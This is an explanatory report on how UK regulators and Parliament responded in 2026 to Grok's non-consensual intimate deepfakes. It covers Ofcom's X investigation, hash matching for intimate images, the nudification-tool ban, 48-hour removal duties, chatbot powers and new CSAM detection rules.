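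Dawes appeared before the Lords Industry and Regulators Committee on 27 January. She said Ofcom was giving "deep thought" to how it could tell the public more about its private conversations with big companies, according to Hersey (2026), in *UK's Ofcom wants to go public on progress with supervised big companies*. She also said Ofcom was "very open" to risk in enforcement because it was working in a new area, and that it was not obliged to consider how regulating technology might affect trade deals with the United States.

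She sent two more letters about Grok in February. One gave Onwurah's committee further information on the intimate deepfakes (Ofcom, 2026). The other, *Letter from Dame Melanie Dawes, Chief Executive, Ofcom on Grok AI* (Dawes, 2026), followed Hayes's complaint and dealt with the protection of women and children online.

Ofcom warned on 3 February that investigations like this typically take months. By early December, this one had taken nearly eleven months. Ofcom had taken about four months to issue a provisional notice against the company behind Undress.cc and just over six to fine it, but that case was much simpler. To prove a breach by X, Ofcom has to judge the systems of a very large platform that can afford to contest every step.

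Ofcom has reason to go carefully, because a court could overturn a rushed decision, and Ofcom would then have lost both the time and the ruling. The delay has also done less damage than it would have if Grok had kept producing images at the rate of early January. But it still leaves women whose pictures Grok altered not knowing whether X broke the law, and other companies launching image tools with no decision to learn from.

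Dawes appeared before MPs again on 20 October, alongside Ofcom's new chair, Sir Ian Cheshire. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Cheshire acknowledged that Ofcom was perceived as slow and legalistic, and thought the remedy was largely better communication, though ultimately performance. He named X as an early example of a company that "has changed", but did not say how. He also said Ofcom would not take "stupid risk profiles" on key legal cases, which sounds more cautious than Dawes did in January.

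Cheshire said of Grok and nudification that "it just appeared", and that Ofcom did not know what had happened until it investigated. That fairly describes how the Act works, since Ofcom has no general power to approve features before launch. But Ofcom had less excuse for being surprised by the kind of harm, because it had fined a nudification site in November 2025 and, five days later, advised companies to test new features for abuse.

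### Free speech and blocking X

When Ofcom opened the case, it answered the charge of censorship by saying that it was "not a censor" and that the Act did not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries could see. This is a good answer in the case of Grok's image editor, because if X stops the editor from undressing people without their consent, users can still post whatever opinions they like.

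Blocking X would cut off all its UK users, 19 million by a figure quoted in PoliticsHome, because of what some had done with one feature. MLex's *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of ‘high bar’* reported that Ofcom kept the option open but stressed how hard it would be to obtain a court order. The threat also became less useful once X had restricted Grok, because the law allows such orders only for ongoing breaches.

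### Ofcom asks for faster powers

On 6 October 2026 Oliver Griffiths of Ofcom wrote to Baroness Keeley of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, suggesting how Parliament might change this. The committee had asked how to strengthen business disruption measures.

To get an interim order, Ofcom must currently show that a provider is *likely* to be breaking its duties and that the harm is too serious for Ofcom to wait until the investigation ends. Griffiths wrote that in practice this takes about as much evidence as a full order. He suggested letting Ofcom apply once it has grounds to *suspect* a breach, if the matter is urgent and there is a risk of serious harm to the public interest.

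Even then a court would have to decide, which takes time. Griffiths therefore suggested a new power for Ofcom, with limits and safeguards, to order a company to take interim action in urgent cases. Of all his suggestions, this would have made the most difference in January. Ofcom could perhaps have told X to switch off the image editor within days and investigated afterwards, without threatening to block the whole site. But Ofcom might restrict a lawful service on a suspicion that turned out to be wrong, so a company would need a quick way to challenge the order.

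His other proposals would mostly help Ofcom act against small overseas sites. They would allow it to seek an order against a site that has blocked UK visitors but could easily let them back in, as Undress.cc could. Ofcom could also seek an order solely because a company had not paid a fine, and could extend an order to copies of a blocked site without returning to court.

According to the letter, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total, but only two providers had paid, £135,000 between them. This is why Ofcom wants help with unpaid fines. One of the two must be the company behind Undress.cc. Griffiths expected larger firms to be more likely to pay, partly because they tend to have assets in the UK that Ofcom can pursue through the courts.

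## New rules on intimate images, nudification tools and child abuse material in 2026

In 2026 Ofcom adopted two measures that Dawes had raised in December 2024: hash matching for adults' intimate images in May, and detection of new child abuse material in November. In April, after the Grok images had exposed gaps in the law, Parliament passed the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which banned nudification tools, set a 48-hour limit for removing intimate images and gave ministers a power over chatbots.

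A rule can apply when someone makes an abusive image, when they first post it, or when other people copy it. A rule that applies only to copying does little against a tool that makes a new image for every request.

| Rule | Who has to act | Position in early December 2026 | Stage it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash matching for intimate images | Large services, pornography sites, file-sharing services and some others, if the risk is high enough | In force since 30 September | Mostly copying |
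| Ban on nudification tools | Anyone who makes or supplies one | Passed; probably in force | Making |
| Ban on tools for making CSAM | Anyone who makes, possesses or supplies one | Passed; apparently not in force | Making |
| 48-hour removal | Platforms and search services | Passed; start date unclear | Copying, after a report |
| Power over chatbots | Ministers first, then chatbot companies | Passed; needs regulations | Potentially making |
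| Detection of new CSAM | Large platforms | Due in February 2027 if Parliament approves | First posting |

### Hash matching for adults' intimate images

Ofcom proposed this measure in June 2025 in a larger package that it planned to decide on in autumn 2026. On 18 February 2026 it brought its decision on this measure forward to May, as MLex's *Platforms told to expect faster decision on UK duty* (2026) reported. At the time, Ofcom hoped the measure would take effect as early as the summer. It published its decision on 18 May. Kanishka Narayan (2026), then the online safety minister, laid the change before Parliament on 1 June, and it came into force on 30 September. The rest of the package is not due until February 2027, so bringing this measure forward saved about five months.

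Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) set out which services should use hash matching. All of them let users post or generate pictures or videos. A large service should use it if its risk of intimate image abuse is medium or high. A smaller service should use it only if the risk is high and it also

- mainly hosts pornography,
- stores or shares files, or
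- has more than 700,000 monthly UK users.

Services need to check only what users communicate publicly, so the measure does not cover a deepfake that a man sends to his friends in a private chat. A separate measure covers search engines.

Ofcom wants services to use a database at least as good as StopNCII.org, according to its *Statement* (2026) on detecting intimate image abuse. The online safety organisation SWGfL runs StopNCII, along with the Revenge Porn Helpline. A woman who has an intimate picture of herself, real or AI-made, can use StopNCII to create a hash of it on her phone or computer. The picture never leaves her device, as SWGfL's chief executive, David Wright, explained in an Ofcom release (2026). Platforms that use the database can then compare uploads with the hash.

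This gives hash matching one way to stop a first posting. If a former partner sends a woman a deepfake and threatens to publish it, she can get its hash into the database before he posts it. But if he makes the picture in secret, she has no file to hash and may learn of it only after strangers have seen it. The measure would also have done little about Grok in January, when the chatbot posted each picture as soon as it had made it.

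Survivors made a similar point about photographs and videos in STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*. One of them, Zoe, called the measure a start but said it did not help women whose attackers had drugged and raped them. Those women may not know whether any pictures exist, and some search the internet for evidence of their abuse. She wanted the sites and their moderators to take responsibility.

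### What a service does after a match

StopNCII never receives a victim's picture, which protects her privacy but also means it can't check what the picture shows. Someone could submit the hash of an ordinary photograph to get it taken down. Open Rights Group (2025), which campaigns for digital rights, warned of a high risk of abuse for this reason. Others also raised the problem of unchecked hashes in Ofcom's consultation, although the measure had broad support among the roughly 50 organisations and individuals who commented on it, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments to the Illegal Content Codes of Practice*.

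In response, Ofcom said that the first time an upload matches an unverified hash, the service should treat the match only as grounds for suspicion and review the picture before deciding whether to delete it. On later matches, it may take the picture down without a review if it has enough confidence in its system. If it finds that the hash belongs to an innocent picture, it should try to get the hash removed from the database. If its moderators find an abusive picture that the database lacks, they should try to get it added.

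Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) allows a service to use software instead of a person for some reviews of whether a picture is intimate. It recommends more human review where the hashes are unverified or where the service has set its matching to catch as much as possible, since both produce more false alarms. Software can rule out a holiday landscape or a politician's portrait fairly easily, but it can't tell whether an adult in a nude picture agreed to its publication, so a malicious report about a lawful nude could still succeed.

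Services should also scan the pictures already on their sites within a reasonable time. They should check new pictures before UK users can see them or as soon as practicable afterwards. They should review the accuracy of the matching at least every six months.

The DSIT memorandum acknowledges a lack of robust quantitative evidence on the measure's benefits. It says Ofcom generally did not put a money value on them but gave significant weight to the psychological and social harm to victims. It also says that reporting systems alone could not deal with the problem, even if companies responded properly to every complaint. The memorandum gives no cost figures, but reports Ofcom's conclusion that the measure was proportionate for every provider it covers. Ofcom did not exempt small companies, because a small site can do a great deal of harm to the people pictured on it.

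### Enforcement from September

On 9 September, before the measure took effect, Ofcom opened an enforcement programme aimed mainly at pornography and instant messaging services, which it considers especially likely to be used for sharing these images. It told companies to have hash matching in place by 30 September or prove that they had something equally effective. SWGfL agreed to share information and expertise. Its research suggests that more than 369,000 women in the UK experience intimate image abuse each year, a figure that covers photographs as well as deepfakes.

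Almudena Lara, Ofcom's online safety policy development director, spoke for the regulator in the September release and promised "robust action" against companies that failed to comply. Dawes does not appear in the release.

By 26 October Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several were adopting StopNCII, and several others had blocked UK visitors. Ofcom also opened investigations into the providers of two adult services, which it declined to name because of the nature of the sites. It is examining whether the providers did enough to prevent intimate image abuse, reduce the risk of it and remove it quickly.

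That is quick by Ofcom's standards, less than four weeks after the measure took effect. But Ofcom has not said how many services "several" means, or how many of the 25 did neither. A service that has blocked UK visitors could let them back in later, and Griffiths raised this gap in Ofcom's powers with peers in October.

Messaging services are a slightly awkward choice because the new measure does not cover private messages. Ofcom can still ask those companies what else they do about the images, since the Act's duties are broader than the measure. Ofcom plans to contact more small, high-risk services next.

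### The ban on nudification tools

The case against Undress.cc had depended on the site's failure to check visitors' ages. Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act, headed *Purported intimate image generators*, covers the tool itself. A person commits an offence by making or adapting a thing for use as such a generator, or by supplying or offering to supply one. The government had already promised a ban in its strategy on violence against women and girls, and it drafted this clause in response to an amendment from Baroness Bertin.

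Ministers explained in a letter that the offence depends on whether a reasonable person would consider that the tool was made or supplied for generating these images, or for helping to generate them (Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). The ban would probably cover a site like Undress.cc, whose selling point is that it removes clothes from photographs. A general image editor is a harder case. Users can misuse an editor built for retouching holiday pictures, but a court would have to decide whether a reasonable person would see nudification as its purpose. It is therefore uncertain whether the ban would apply to a chatbot like Grok.

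The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) says the offence targets people who provide and distribute the software. Someone who uses it to make a nude image from a colleague's photograph commits the separate offence of creating the image, in force since February. The police and prosecutors enforce both offences, so Ofcom can't fine a company for breaking section 99. A developer abroad may be as hard to prosecute as an overseas website is to fine.

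The Act became law on 29 April 2026. The next day, UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reported that making, supplying or offering these tools was now illegal. But a new Act does not always take effect at once, as the delay over the offence of creating a deepfake showed. The government's legislation website labels provisions not yet in force "Prospective", and section 99 does not have that label. This suggests that the ban applies, though it is weaker evidence than a published start date.

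The site does put that label on section 72, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, which bans tools for creating child abuse images. This offence is stricter because it also covers possession. Someone who has an AI model adapted to produce CSAM on their laptop would commit the offence even if they never supplied the model to anyone or made an image with it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet on child sexual abuse material.

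Both bans target the creation of images, and could prevent far more of them than a rule about individual uploads because one tool can serve thousands of users. Neither ban deals with images that already exist. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act* overview explains that courts can order people convicted of intimate image offences to delete the images, and must give reasons if they decide not to.

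### Removal within 48 hours

In February, the government announced a requirement to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report, and Parliament included it in the Crime and Policing Act. A company that fails to act could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or lose access to the UK market, according to *Non-consensual intimate images* by the law firm JMW.

The government also wanted victims to have to report an image only once. UKTN reported that companies must remove copies as well as the original upload, and that the Act lets the government create a secure "do not share" list, which platforms could use to recognise the images. Without such a list, a victim who got a picture removed from one site might find it on others and have to report it again to each.

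According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), the rule would require search engines to have a faster complaints procedure for users and "affected persons" who had reported an intimate image, so a victim could complain without being a user of the search engine. The amendment defined intimate image content by reference to the offence of *sharing* such an image, so it would not cover a deepfake that its maker had not shared.

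The rule applies after a picture is first posted, and mainly limits copying. On a large platform, people can save a popular picture and repost it elsewhere within minutes, long before the two-day deadline. But the deadline could make a big difference on a pornography site that used to ignore complaints, where a picture might otherwise have stayed up for years.

It is less clear when companies must start meeting the deadline. UKTN wrote in April that they were "now legally required" to do so. Ofcom mentioned the new law in its May and September releases but gave no start date. In September it promised to consult by the end of 2026 on changing its codes to reflect the deadline. The hash matching measure took 15 months from consultation to taking effect, even on a fast track. At that pace, the code's measures on 48-hour removal would not apply until early 2028, although the duty in the Act can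 take effect before then.

### Bringing more chatbots under the Act

The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers extend online safety duties to chatbots, but companies that now fall outside the Online Safety Act will have no new duties until ministers make regulations. News reports in April differed on this point. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) correctly said chatbots were "set to be brought into scope", while UKTN reported that chatbots such as Grok "are required" to protect users from illegal content.

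The power matters most for tools like standalone Grok, which Ofcom said in February it could not investigate for creating illegal images. Regulations could require xAI to reduce the risk that its chatbot creates a sexual deepfake, even if only the person who asked for it sees the result. This would place the duty on a company that can change the model. The nudification ban might never apply to a general chatbot, so these regulations could prove more useful than the ban.

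How useful the rules are depends on what ministers write into them. Ministers could ask for little more than a reporting button, or they could require companies to test, before releasing a model, whether it will generate nude images of strangers.

### The child abuse measures of November 2026

On 16 November Ofcom finished most of the package it had proposed in June 2025 (Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 2026). The trade news site Telecompaper attributed the stronger rules to the growth of child sexual abuse material "enabled by AI technology" (*Ofcom announces stronger online safety rules to protect children*). Ministers laid the measures before Parliament the same day. If Parliament approves the measures, they will take effect in February 2027.

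Martin (2026) reported in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that large platforms will have to look for previously unseen CSAM. This is the most important change for AI-made images. Unlike hash matching, software that classifies pictures by their content can catch a new one when it is first posted, whether it came from a camera or an image generator.

The rule, however, applies only to content that users share publicly. If it covers only large platforms, as Martin's account suggests, it will also miss small file-sharing services, which Ofcom had found offenders were particularly likely to exploit. It also can't stop anyone from making the images at home; the ban on the tools is meant to prevent that.

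Other measures apply more widely:

- Pornography sites will have to use hash matching to find known CSAM.
- All platforms that host users' content must permanently ban adults whom they discover sharing CSAM or grooming children. There are exceptions for victims, and possibly for people who promptly report images they never wanted, since abusers sometimes send CSAM to harass the recipient.
- On encrypted services, platforms may judge a whole group by its picture, its description or coded terms that a British police report supports.

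Ofcom accepted that the last of these "may interfere significantly with users' privacy". Some campaigners wanted client-side scanning instead, in which software checks pictures on a person's phone before the app encrypts and sends them. Supporters say nothing else can find CSAM in encrypted messages, while security researchers and privacy groups say it defeats the point of encryption. Ofcom said it had no power under the Act to regulate devices.

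Ofcom's separate power to require accredited technology extends to private messages. The government's accuracy standards came into force in September, but Ofcom has not yet announced that any tool has met them.

The government's release, *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026), quotes the minister Ian Murray and the IWF, but nobody from Ofcom. Hannah Swirsky, the IWF's head of policy, welcomed the duty to act on unknown material but said there was "more work to be done". The release gives no figure for how much CSAM is AI-made, so it offers no baseline for judging the new rules.

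There is no matching rule for adults, so no Ofcom code recommends that large platforms use software to recognise new deepfakes of them. Ofcom said it had a high degree of confidence only in the tools that detect CSAM images, and dropped a plan to make platforms detect fraud automatically. Images of adults also raise the question of consent, because a woman may have chosen to publish a nude picture of herself, whereas any sexual image of a child is illegal. Ofcom plans to consult in 2027 on how to tackle harms other than CSAM.
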